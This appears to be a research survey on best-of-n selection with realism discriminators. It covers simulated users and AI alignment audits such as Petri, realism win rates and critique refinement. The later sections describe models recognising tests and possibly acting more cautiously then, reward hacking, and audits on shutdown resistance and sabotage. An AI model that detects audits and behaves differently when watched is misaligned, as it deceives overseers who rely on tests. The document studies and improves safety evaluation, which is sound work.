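| Assumption about the scorer | Small mean squared error on ordinary outputs | Rarely puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order |
| Assumption about the generator | Produces good outputs often enough on average | Makes few good outputs extremely rare |
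| Best-of-n with the best n | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can select errors | Can select errors |

The result for average reward holds because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as common as it was. So if the scorer's mean squared error is ε² on ordinary outputs, it is at most nε² on selected ones, and the average error is at most √n ε. With ε² = 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.01 without selection and 0.1 at n = 100.

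The user has to balance this growing error against the chance of missing good outputs when n is small. Even with the best n, best-of-n's worst-case regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n achieves the better rate if no good output is much rarer under the generator than under the policy used for comparison, but they consider this condition unrealistic for most language models.

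Their alternative applies pessimism to the whole distribution. It gives zero weight to outputs below a cut-off score and a weight that rises linearly above it, then uses rejection sampling. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so the user can increase n without weakening the guarantee. On GSM8K, its accuracy did not decline at large n as best-of-n's did. Yu and colleagues call it too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them.

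The worst cases behind the ε^(2/3) result matter much less for win rate, because they depend on rare outputs with large differences in true reward, and a win rate only counts which of two outputs is better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also argues that squared error is an odd way to judge a scorer for best-of-n, since doubling every score changes the squared error but not the selected output. In the earlier experiments, plain best-of-n with the best n mostly did at least as well as the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples.

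The user must still find the best n, which may differ from prompt to prompt. The paper therefore proposes drawing n candidates and picking one at random from the top 1/M of them. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, the method picks from the best 100. The watermarked pictures from the rare-flaw example would then make up about 1% of the output instead of 63%, and a larger n would not raise their share.

Di, Ji and colleagues (*Best-of-Majority*, 2025) propose another safeguard for questions with a single correct answer. Their method discards answers that appear rarely among the candidates, then keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. They prove that best-of-n's worst-case regret grows with n while their method's does not, and their method outperformed best-of-n on maths problems. It depends on many candidates giving the same final answer, which hardly ever happens with pictures or long texts.

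### What carries over to realism discriminators

The rare-flaw calculation and the limit on the scorer's average error apply to any score, including a realism score. But the experiments by Yu and colleagues, Aminian and colleagues, and Landesberg all tested scorers of correctness or quality, so their turning points don't show at which n a realism discriminator starts to do harm. That n could be 8 or 8,000, depending on the generator and the discriminator.

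Realism discriminators can make the dangerous kind of error, as Bakhtin and colleagues' text discriminators did when they rated random tokens above real text.

One argument from the dispute is weaker for realism. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons between pairs of responses show only differences between rewards, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero. A density ratio is a definite number, so we can ask how far off an estimate is. But best-of-n can be optimal by average score or win rate and still distort the distribution.

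The remedies could make that distortion worse. A penalty on unusual candidates lowers the scores of rare but realistic outputs as well as flawed ones. The dogs on surfboards from the worked example should become ten times as common, but the penalty would probably make them rarer. Picking from the top tenth has a similar drawback. With the four kinds of dog picture, it would return only beach dogs, even with a perfect discriminator.

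Soft best-of-n still targets the real distribution when its settings make it equivalent to resampling, but how well it limits flawed outputs then depends on how high the discriminator scores them. If the watermarked pictures score 0.95, their apparent density ratio is 19, and their share approaches 1.9% as n grows. If they score 0.9999, their share approaches 91%. Capping the ratios at 20 would limit that share to about 2%, but outputs with a true ratio above 20 would then remain too rare.

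## Simulated social media users: picking the most human-like of 20 replies

Some social scientists simulate online discussions with language models, which is informative only if the models write like real people. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tried to make the models more convincing with best-of-n. Each model wrote 20 replies to a post, one classifier chose the most human-like reply, and a different classifier tested it.

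### The replies and the prompts

The real replies came from 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts, each treated as one user. With 20 replies per user, the models had about 16,000 replies to imitate, one sentence at a time. Pagan and colleagues used nine open-weight models. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, a version of Llama 3.1, had 70 billion.

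They tried five settings. The simplest was a prompt to write a short reply to the post. The next added a description of the user, which GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. The third added ten of those replies as examples of style, and the fourth added earlier posts on related subjects. In the fifth, they also fine-tuned the model on the training data.

They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify replies as human or AI, using equal numbers of each. They tested it on held-out replies and averaged three training runs. With the user description, a common method in such simulations, accuracy never fell below 85% for any model on any platform, and the description made almost no difference. Style examples lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points and related posts by another 2 to 10, while fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. For models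 without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the classifier's accuracy was mostly 75% to 85% under their best settings. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

### Choosing one reply in 20

Pagan and colleagues then took the best setting for each model, generated 20 candidates per post, and compared two selection rules.

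The first rule keeps the candidate most likely to pass as human. The selector is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs are measurements such as word count, average word length, emoji, sentiment and toxicity. The researchers split the replies into groups by user and scored each group with a forest trained on the other groups, so that no forest scored users from its own training data.

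The second rule keeps the candidate closest in meaning to what the real person wrote. A language model converts each reply into a list of numbers, and the rule compares each candidate's list with the real reply's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for an exact match and near 0 for unrelated texts. This rule needs the real reply, so it can't work for simulating a new conversation, but it shows how close the best of the 20 candidates comes to the real reply.

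Choosing the most human-like reply typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, and by more than 15 for one model, Apertus. The paper gives overall accuracy after optimisation as 70% to 80%. Selection hardly helped Qwen, probably because its 20 candidates were too similar. Choosing by meaning sometimes made replies nearly as hard to detect, but often had little effect.

These accuracies also put a lower limit on the total variation distance, d, between the generated replies and human writing. The best possible classifier labels each text as coming from whichever source produces it more often. With equal numbers of texts from both sources, its accuracy is (1 + d)/2. No classifier can do better, so an accuracy of 85% implies a distance of at least 0.7, and 70% to 80% implies at least 0.4 to 0.6, apart from sampling error. Even the selected replies were therefore far from the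 distribution of human replies.

### Was the judge retrained?

A different type of classifier judged the replies, so the improvement is not just a rise in the selector's own score. It also matters whether the judge had trained on selected replies. Suppose 30% of real replies are hostile but only 10% of the generator's are, and real and generated replies don't otherwise differ. Hostile replies then have a density ratio of 3, and best-of-20 returns one whenever the batch contains one, which happens 88% of the time. Selection therefore increases the distance from the real distribution from 0.2 to 0.58.

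A judge trained on the unselected replies has learned that hostility is a sign of a human author. Selection would reduce its accuracy from 60% to 21%, so the simulation would seem to have improved greatly. But a judge retrained on the selected replies would learn that hostility is a sign of a simulated author, and its accuracy would rise to 79%.

Pagan and colleagues describe training a classifier on each set of AI replies, and they give error bars from three training runs for the selected replies too. So they probably retrained the classifier after selection, although they don't say so. If they did, the drop in accuracy is good evidence that selection made the replies more like human writing.

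They did not measure diversity across the selected replies. Their vocabulary and repetition measures apply within a single reply, and they compared the replies' topics with those of human writing only before selection. A retrained judge would detect some kinds of narrowing, such as a joke that appears in every tenth reply. But it evaluates one reply at a time, so it can't distinguish a population in which everyone is hostile half the time from one in which half the users are always hostile.

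### Human-likeness and meaning

Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and meaning are competing goals. The table gives the median similarity between simulated and real replies.

| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User description, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt setting, no selection | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Most human-like of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
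| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The second row comes from a separate comparison. The first row's medians were up to 0.02 lower in that comparison than they are here, so small differences mean little.

The most human-like replies were less similar to the real ones than replies from the simpler prompt were, mostly because the prompt had changed. Choosing the most human-like of 20 replies barely changed similarity, whereas choosing by meaning nearly doubled it, so the main drawback of selecting for human-likeness was giving up the gain from selecting for meaning.

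If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 candidates scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Any other property shifts by 1.87 standard deviations times its correlation with the score. A property with a correlation of 0 stays the same, and one with a correlation of −0.5 falls by 0.93 standard deviations.

The two rules picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% for two random picks, which suggests that the correlation between their scores was small. If both scores follow bell curves, an overlap of 10% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. A correlation of −0.2 would reduce the overlap to about 2%, so a real conflict between the two properties should have produced less overlap than chance.

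Pagan and colleagues suggest that a candidate is rarely both human-like and close in meaning to the real reply. But if the two scores were uncorrelated, choosing the candidate with the highest sum of standardised scores would raise each score by an average of 1.32 standard deviations, or 71% of the gain from selecting on that score alone. The researchers didn't test a combined score, and using one in practice would require a measure of meaning that doesn't rely on the real reply.

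Similarity to one real reply is also an imperfect target. People could answer the same post in many ways, so even a perfect simulator would often write something different from the real reply. The 0.51 on Bluesky comes from choosing candidates by their similarity to the real reply, using the same measure that then scored the result.

Whether selecting for human-likeness preserves meaning also depends on what information the discriminator is given. The random forest had measurements of the reply but not the post, so a fluent reply on the wrong subject could score well. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave their discriminator the user's task as well as the messages. They trained UserLM-2.0, which simulates people using a chatbot, with rewards for sounding natural and for conveying the whole task. When they removed the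 reward for conveying the task, the simulated users still conveyed 90% of it, up from 76% before this training. The researchers suggest that the discriminator had learned to rate complete requests as more human-like because real users make them.

### How much simulated users vary

Simulated users tend to be too similar to one another even before any selection. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment, using that person's profile. Within each conversation domain, they measured how much every pair of users' messages differed in meaning, and simulated users differed much less than real ones. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these differences for real and simulated users was above 0.90 in every domain, where 1 would mean no overlap. The contrast was greatest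 in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most.

The topics differed too. Simulated users favoured general debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. An automated grader rated the naturalness of real users at 7.3 on a ten-point scale and that of simulated users at 2.3. Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a simple prompting method with an older model, so better simulators are possible.

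Newer models still have related problems when they play users without special training. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of a set of tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% with three frontier models playing the users, because the simulated users were too cooperative. With purpose-built simulators, the agent's completion rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

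Instruction tuning may be part of the cause. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that this tuning gives models a uniform, assistant-like voice and that simulations should use base models instead. Pagan and colleagues found low detection rates for base models, which fits this view.

Best-of-20 can't restore subjects that the model never raises, and if the realistic-sounding candidates are also alike, selection will narrow the population further.

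### Retraining the discriminator

Several researchers use discriminators to train the simulator rather than to filter its output. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) does this to simulate users of a mental health chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 160,000 real sessions, then trained a discriminator to estimate, after each user message, the probability D that the session was real. Each message's reward is the change it causes in the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)). If the discriminator is ideal and the chatbot's turns carry no evidence of whether the session is real, this reward equals the logarithm of the message's density ratio given the conversation so far.

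The method finds the two messages with the lowest rewards in each simulated session, generates eight alternatives for each, and trains the simulator to prefer the highest-scoring alternative. It therefore uses best-of-8 to produce training examples. To avoid overcorrecting, the researchers keep only pairs in which the preferred message has a positive reward and the rejected one a negative reward.

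After each round, they train a new discriminator on output from the latest simulator only. This protects diversity, because a phrase that the simulator has begun to overuse then has a density ratio below 1 and loses its advantage. Best-of-n with a fixed discriminator doesn't correct for this overuse.

In real sessions, 96.5% of three-word sequences were unique within the session. In simulated sessions, 86.7% were unique after fine-tuning and 94.8% after three rounds of adversarial training. When members of the research team saw a real and a simulated session side by side, they identified the real one 67% of the time at first and 55% at the end. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between the rate of problems with simulated users and the rate with real users rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

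Counting unique sequences within a session doesn't show whether different users sound different. In a second test, on a public set of booking dialogues called MultiWOZ, the share of unique three-word sequences rose from 23% to 46%, against 47% for real users. These low values suggest that the researchers pooled all the dialogues, which would make this test more informative about differences between users. Zhu and colleagues still list reduced variety of phrasing as a limitation.

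Gul and colleagues tested whether retraining the discriminator matters. When they retrained it every 25 steps, 71.8% of UserLM-2.0's conversations passed their naturalness test. The pass rate fell to 11.3% when they froze it, lower than the 42.0% with no naturalness reward, because the simulator had settled on a narrow range of word and turn counts that reliably fooled the frozen discriminator.

Their test is lenient, though, because a conversation passes if any one of three discriminators scores it at least 0.5. The strictest of the three is trained separately on each simulator's output. It gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Real conversations averaged 96.4%. Retraining prevented the worst collapse, but the finished simulator still had a recognisable style.

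### Rewarding coverage

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) preserves diversity by including it in the score used to select programs that generate customer behavior. The study uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. Each program writes instructions for how the simulated customers should behave, while their tasks stay the same. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps versions that score well.

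The score has two parts, both based on 19 measurements of a customer's messages, such as words per turn, politeness and how often the customer objects. A random forest estimates how human each conversation looks. A coverage term measures the distance from each real customer to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated customer to the nearest real one. Ten copies of one convincing customer would score poorly on coverage, because most real customers would be far from it. The weight on coverage grows during the search, as the number of customers per task rises from five to ten. The search also archives programs with different combinations of human-likeness and coverage.

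The researchers train the random forest once, on real customers and the default simulator. They recognise that evolution could favour customers that the forest wrongly classes as human, and the coverage term is meant to guard against this. On the shop tasks, with Qwen3-Next playing the customers, human-likeness rose from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60, almost equal to the 0.61 for small groups of real customers. Asking a model for ten different personas gave a coverage of only 0.10. In a blinded test with another model, people judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator.

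Coverage, like recall, barely reflects proportions, but the study also compares the distributions of each measurement. The evolved customers overlapped with the real ones by 79% on average, and the default ones by 56%. Overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, so the average distances are 0.21 and 0.44. Because these figures compare each measurement separately, they could miss unrealistic combinations, such as customers who are both very polite and very quick to object.

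Simulated users can also score high on the discriminator and still differ greatly from real people. On conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, the evolved users had an average human-likeness of 0.990, almost the same as real people's 0.989, but their coverage was 0.53, against 0.70 for real people. On a separate measure of how users ask for and respond to clarification, the evolved users scored 35%, slightly worse than the default simulator's 37% and far below real people's 86%.

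*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which generates tutoring and emotional-support conversations, reports coverage separately because a discriminator's success doesn't show whether the generated conversations are unrealistic, too uniform or copied from the training data. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) measures how much wording each simulated conversation shares with the others, and how much the mix of user behaviours differs from the real one. Applying both measures to Pagan and colleagues' replies before and after selection would show how much variety best-of-20 removed.

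## Realism win rate: testing whether an AI audit passes as real use

Safety tests also use simulated users. In an alignment audit, one language model, the auditor, plays the user and the surrounding computer system for another model, the target. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, the auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short brief on which behaviour to probe. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), sends messages as the user, and makes up the results when the target runs a command or opens a file. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic says automation became necessary because models can now do far more than researchers can test by hand.

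### Evaluation awareness

An audit is informative only if the target behaves as it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, could make models look safer than they are, because they may act more cautiously during a test.

Current models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected a test.

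It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test in a model's written reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

Researchers can count how often a target says it suspects a test, but a target may suspect one without saying so. They can also ask a model directly which transcript comes from a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and the second as closer to an upper bound, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted.

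### How the win rate works

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, ask the direct question about pairs of transcripts. They built on a similar test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair an audit transcript with a transcript of real use.
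2. Tell a judge model that one of the two comes from a test, and ask it to rank them by realism.
3. Repeat this with every transcript in a set of real ones.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the audit as more realistic.

This share is the realism win rate. An audit that beats 5 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 20%.

A realism win rate of 0% means the judge identifies the audit every time. At 50%, it does no better than chance, either because the audits are realistic or because the judge is poor at the task. Above 50%, the judge is wrong more often than right, so it detects a difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a win rate of 66% when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged audits of itself.

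Selection can also push the rate above 50%. In the worked example with dog pictures, if the judge is the discriminator that is ideal for the unfiltered pictures and ties count as half a win, the unfiltered pictures win 35% of the time against real photographs. Best-of-2 raises the win rate to 50.5% and best-of-4 to 65%, although the best-of-4 pictures are further from the real distribution than the unfiltered ones. As with the simulated social media replies, the judge has to be retrained on the selected samples. An ideal judge would then keep the win rate at 50% or below.

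A low win rate is easier to interpret. If the total variation distance between audits and real transcripts is d, the two distributions share a portion of size 1 − d. With probability (1 − d)², both transcripts in a pair come from this shared portion, and any judge will misidentify about half of those pairs if the order is random. The win rate therefore cannot fall below (1 − d)²/2, apart from sampling error. A win rate of 5% implies a distance of at least 0.68.

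### Real system prompts, tools and codebases

By default, Petri's auditor has to invent the target's system prompt, tools and code, and a capable model may notice that they are fake. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real ones, with an index and tools for reading and copying the files.

The researchers tested the library on reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Each of five seed instructions told the auditor to ask for a bug fix, include a test that no correct code could pass, and tell the target not to change the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and, with extended reasoning, the judge. They ran 10 audits per seed instruction and compared them with 25 real sessions in which one of the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

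The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The library also did better than Petri's realism filter, which makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. By the formula above, the distance from real sessions was at least 0.70 without the library and at least 0.19 with it. A better judge might find a larger distance in either case.

In one scenario, the researchers also examined the judge's reasoning when it correctly identified an audit. With the library, the judge said the transcript was "too clean" much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a more complicated codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

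The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. It rose slightly with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, but the error bars were wide. Recognising a test may make little difference to this behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise, since the judge picked them out two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure of its situation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

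### When the task reveals the test

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of evaluation awareness. The environment can reveal a test, for instance through a fake-looking tool result, and so can the task itself, if users rarely ask for it.

Researchers summarised real coding tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and had an auditor simulate those tasks with a realistic system prompt and tools. Most of the models they tested did worse than chance at picking out the simulated version, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But when the auditor used the same system prompt and tools for scenarios that gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research, every model could tell the audits from real use, often citing the high stakes as a reason.

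Kissane and colleagues found the same problem in an audit that tests whether a model resists being shut down. Even with the library of real materials, the win rate was near 0% against a mix of coding sessions and unusual or harmful chats. Rewriting the seed instruction to make the scenario more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

### Why realistic messages did not make realistic conversations

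In a companion study, the same group used Llama 3.1 405B, a base model without assistant training, to write the user's messages. They showed it many real opening messages from WildChat, each with a short description. Petri's auditor could then describe a message, receive several versions and send one. The audits covered five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with 10 audits for each. The real transcripts were 25 WildChat conversations with people in vulnerable or unusual situations.

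The generator raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, close to chance, when the judge saw only the first message, but made no improvement when the judge saw whole transcripts.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts with the generator, down from 21%, but still often cited harmful subject matter and conversations that developed too neatly. The simulated users tested the assistant's reasoning step by step, which someone in a real crisis rarely does, and more natural wording does not change that.

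Small differences between audit messages and real ones can accumulate over a conversation. A message's density ratio is its probability in real use divided by its probability in an audit, given the messages before it. A conversation's ratio is the product of its messages' ratios. Suppose the first message has a ratio of 1, so it is equally likely in both settings, and each of the next ten has a ratio of 0.8. The whole conversation then has a ratio of 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so it is about nine times as likely in an audit as in real use, although no message would look suspicious by itself. A selector that scored each message without its context would miss this.

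### Real conversations that the judge takes for tests

Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with each other. They used 10 Claude Code sessions, 10 WildChat conversations involving harmful requests, and 10 with users in vulnerable or unusual situations. Sonnet 4.5 rated the coding sessions most realistic, the vulnerable or unusual situations next, and the harmful conversations least realistic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

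The companion study found a similar pattern in the judge's mistakes. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely an overly neat story, so neatness was the more reliable clue.

Even an ideal discriminator would tend to classify harmful conversations as tests if they were much more common in audits than in real use. Suppose they make up 1% of real conversations and 50% of an auditor's. The density ratio of real to audit conversations is then 0.02 for harmful conversations and 1.98 for ordinary ones. The discriminator would correctly give harmful conversations a very low score, including those from real use.

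Selecting with such a judge would remove these rare cases. If candidates come from the whole mix of conversations, best-of-n returns a harmful one only when all n candidates are harmful. This happens 6% of the time with n = 4 and 0.4% with n = 8, which is less than half the real share of 1%. Rejection sampling with the same density ratios would return harmful conversations exactly 1% of the time.

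A judge that associates harmful requests and unusual, high-stakes situations with tests will favour milder candidates. This is a serious drawback for audits that keep the most deployment-like of several candidate messages, because many audits are about such requests and situations. The comparison set should include real conversations about the same kind of situation, because the audit needs to resemble those conversations.

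*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests whether coding agents take actions that the user never authorised. Its comparison set of 30 real sessions included 10 in which the agent misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone would not reveal an audit. Real sessions had a win rate of 43% against this set, which is a better reference point than 50% for this judge and these transcripts.

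Their audits began with part of a real session, which the auditor continued for up to three exchanges. These audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. The real opening probably explains much of the difference, because the judge read it along with the simulated continuation. The 43% and 42% are both based on the same ten sessions, so the reference point is uncertain.

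### The order of the transcripts

In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon found that the win rate depends heavily on which transcript the judge reads first. The study used 10 Petri audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with oversight, and 10 technical conversations from WildChat. The judges were Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model. Each judge compared every audit with every real conversation three times in each order.

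Both judges rated an audit as more realistic when it appeared second. Moving it from first to second position raised the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it appeared first and "a genuine research implementation" when it appeared second.

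Model judges have this problem in other tasks too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges choosing between two summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the setup.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. This treats all audits equally, but it doesn't remove the bias from the average. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript as the real one 40% of the time, regardless of content, and otherwise always identifies the audit. The audit wins 40% of the time when shown second and never when shown first, so its average win rate is 20%, when it would be 0% without the bias.

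### Pairs against separate scores

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately, from 0 for definitely synthetic to 10 for definitely real. No audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, so comparing these scores would give a win rate of 0%. The actual win rates, averaged over both orders, were 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

Position bias may explain part of this disagreement. If it works as in the example above, it adds half the difference between the two positions to the average, which is about 4 points for Opus 4.5 and 15 to 22 points for Sonnet 4.5. That would account for most of Opus 4.5's win rate but leave much of Sonnet 4.5's unexplained. The prediction of 0% is also strict, because it treats any difference between two average scores as a certain loss for the audit. Seeing a second transcript may also make the judge less certain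 about the first.

Neither format is clearly better. Separate scoring is closer to the target's situation, since a target sees only its own conversation. But in the study by Kissane and colleagues, when Sonnet 4.5 scored sessions separately, it sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. The win rate varied more smoothly, which makes small improvements easier to detect.

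Menon's 300 comparisons per scenario reused the same five audits and ten real conversations, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent pairs would. Both judges were Anthropic models. The result shows that the order can matter a great deal, but the size of the effect could be quite different with other judges and transcripts.

### What a win rate can be compared with

Win rates from different judges can't be compared directly. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used each target to judge standard Petri audits of itself, the win rate was 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. A rate of 30% from a weak judge could therefore come from less realistic audits than a rate of 10% from a strong one.

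Changing which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts could also change the win rate, even if the audits stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 11% of the variance in how test-like real conversations seemed, and that every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

The same judge can rank two versions of an audit differently depending on whether it compares them with each other or with real sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues had auditors re-create ordinary coding tasks in two ways. The judge preferred the first version in 59% of direct comparisons, but that version had a slightly lower win rate against real sessions (13.6%, compared with 15.8% for the second). The same contradiction appeared in some individual tasks, so realism may not be a single quantity that a judge can measure consistently.

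These problems affect the level of the win rate more than they affect a comparison between two sets of audits that uses the same judge, the same real transcripts and a balanced order. Menon recommends using the win rate alongside other measures, as do Kissane and colleagues. In the reward-hacking audits, the library of real materials also improved the separate realism ratings and reduced how often the target said it suspected a test. Together, these results are better evidence of increased realism than the rise in win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% alone.

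## AI audits that keep the most deployment-like message

A model that can recognise test transcripts can also help make tests harder to recognise, by checking each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it. Petri does a simple version of this by sending implausible messages back for a rewrite. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, the auditor writes several candidates for each message and sends the one that a copy of the target finds most like deployment. The win rate rose for all four targets in their main experiment, but revising the messages helped much more than choosing between them, and the revised audits no longer tested quite the same things.

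### Petri's realism filter

Anthropic added the realism filter in Petri 2.0. A language model prompted as a classifier reads each action the auditor is about to take and sends back any that look implausible for a rewrite before anything reaches the target.

Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri's development from Anthropic, describes the current version of the filter in *Approvals*. The filter covers user messages, system prompts and made-up tool results. A classifier scores each action from 0 to 1, and by default an action needs at least 0.6 to pass. If it fails, the auditor receives an explanation of what gave the test away and how to fix it. Typical giveaways are placeholder names such as Acme Corp, suspiciously round numbers, and system prompts without the boilerplate and formatting quirks of real ones. The filter therefore combines a hard threshold with feedback, and the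 feedback can lead the auditor to write something it would not have produced otherwise.

A filter that removed everything unusual would also remove details the test needs. Anthropic therefore relied on the distinction that Souly and colleagues draw between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. Unusual authority, sensitive information and contradictory goals can all suggest a test, but many seed instructions need them. Inconsistent tool results, implausible users and obvious bait are usually avoidable. The classifier is also given the seed instruction, so that it can assess whether an action would reveal the test while allowing for what the seed requires. Anthropic admits that the boundary between task and environment is not always clear and that the classifier sometimes rejects too much or too little.

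Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. It added specific names and places, removed statements that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for misbehaviour subtler and placed them later. On Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37% with the filter alone, 22% with the revised seeds alone and 47% with both.

Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several models took fewer unrequested drastic actions. Judging from the transcripts, some targets seem to have missed the opportunities, which now came late and among mundane material. A target that overlooks an opportunity can score as well as one that notices it and declines, so a more realistic audit can be a weaker test. This matters because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

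### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues call their method critique refinement. On each of its turns, the auditor goes through these steps:

1. The auditor writes a candidate action, which becomes the champion.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation and the candidate, and suggests how to make it look more like deployment.
3. The auditor writes a revised version.
4. Another copy of the target compares the champion with the revision, as two continuations of the same conversation, and picks the one that looks more like deployment. The winner is the new champion.
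5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Several of these chains can run in parallel. The best candidate from each chain then enters a knockout tournament, and the winner goes to the target. The auditor does not retain the losing candidates or the critiques. With two rounds and four chains, a single turn requires 12 candidates, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons.

The copy that compares candidates has to answer immediately, without reasoning, and isn't told what a realistic message looks like. The researchers chose this setup to capture the cues that make a target suspicious when nobody has asked it about tests. In pilot experiments, a prompt based on Petri's detailed realism filter did no better than a short question.

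The copy that writes critiques does see the seed instruction. When it didn't, it tended to call any adversarial message unrealistic and steer the auditor towards harmless conversation. The prompts also tell both models to preserve the test and, after 15 of the 30 turns, press the auditor to carry it out.

#### The version closest to plain best-of-n

An alternative version scores each candidate separately. A copy of the target reads the conversation with the candidate added and answers with one letter, A for audit or D for deployment. The probabilities it gives to the two letters imply a probability of deployment, and the auditor sends the candidate for which this is highest. Without the critiques, this is plain best-of-n, with the auditor as the generator and the copy of the target as the discriminator.

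Unlike the discriminators for images and text, this one was not trained on labelled examples from the two sources, so there is little reason to expect its probabilities to give correct density ratios. Best-of-n needs only the ranking, however. Training a discriminator may be difficult. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes one attempt to train a generator of user messages and a discriminator against each other. The training was unstable and never converged, and the researchers soon gave up on it.

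The rule for choosing between candidates made only a modest difference. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared three rules on Sonnet 4.6, each with four rounds of revision. The win rate rose from 12% to 29% with the letter probabilities, to 30% with pairwise comparisons, and to 37% when the model wrote its probability as a number. The comparison used only 50 seed instructions, so these differences are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

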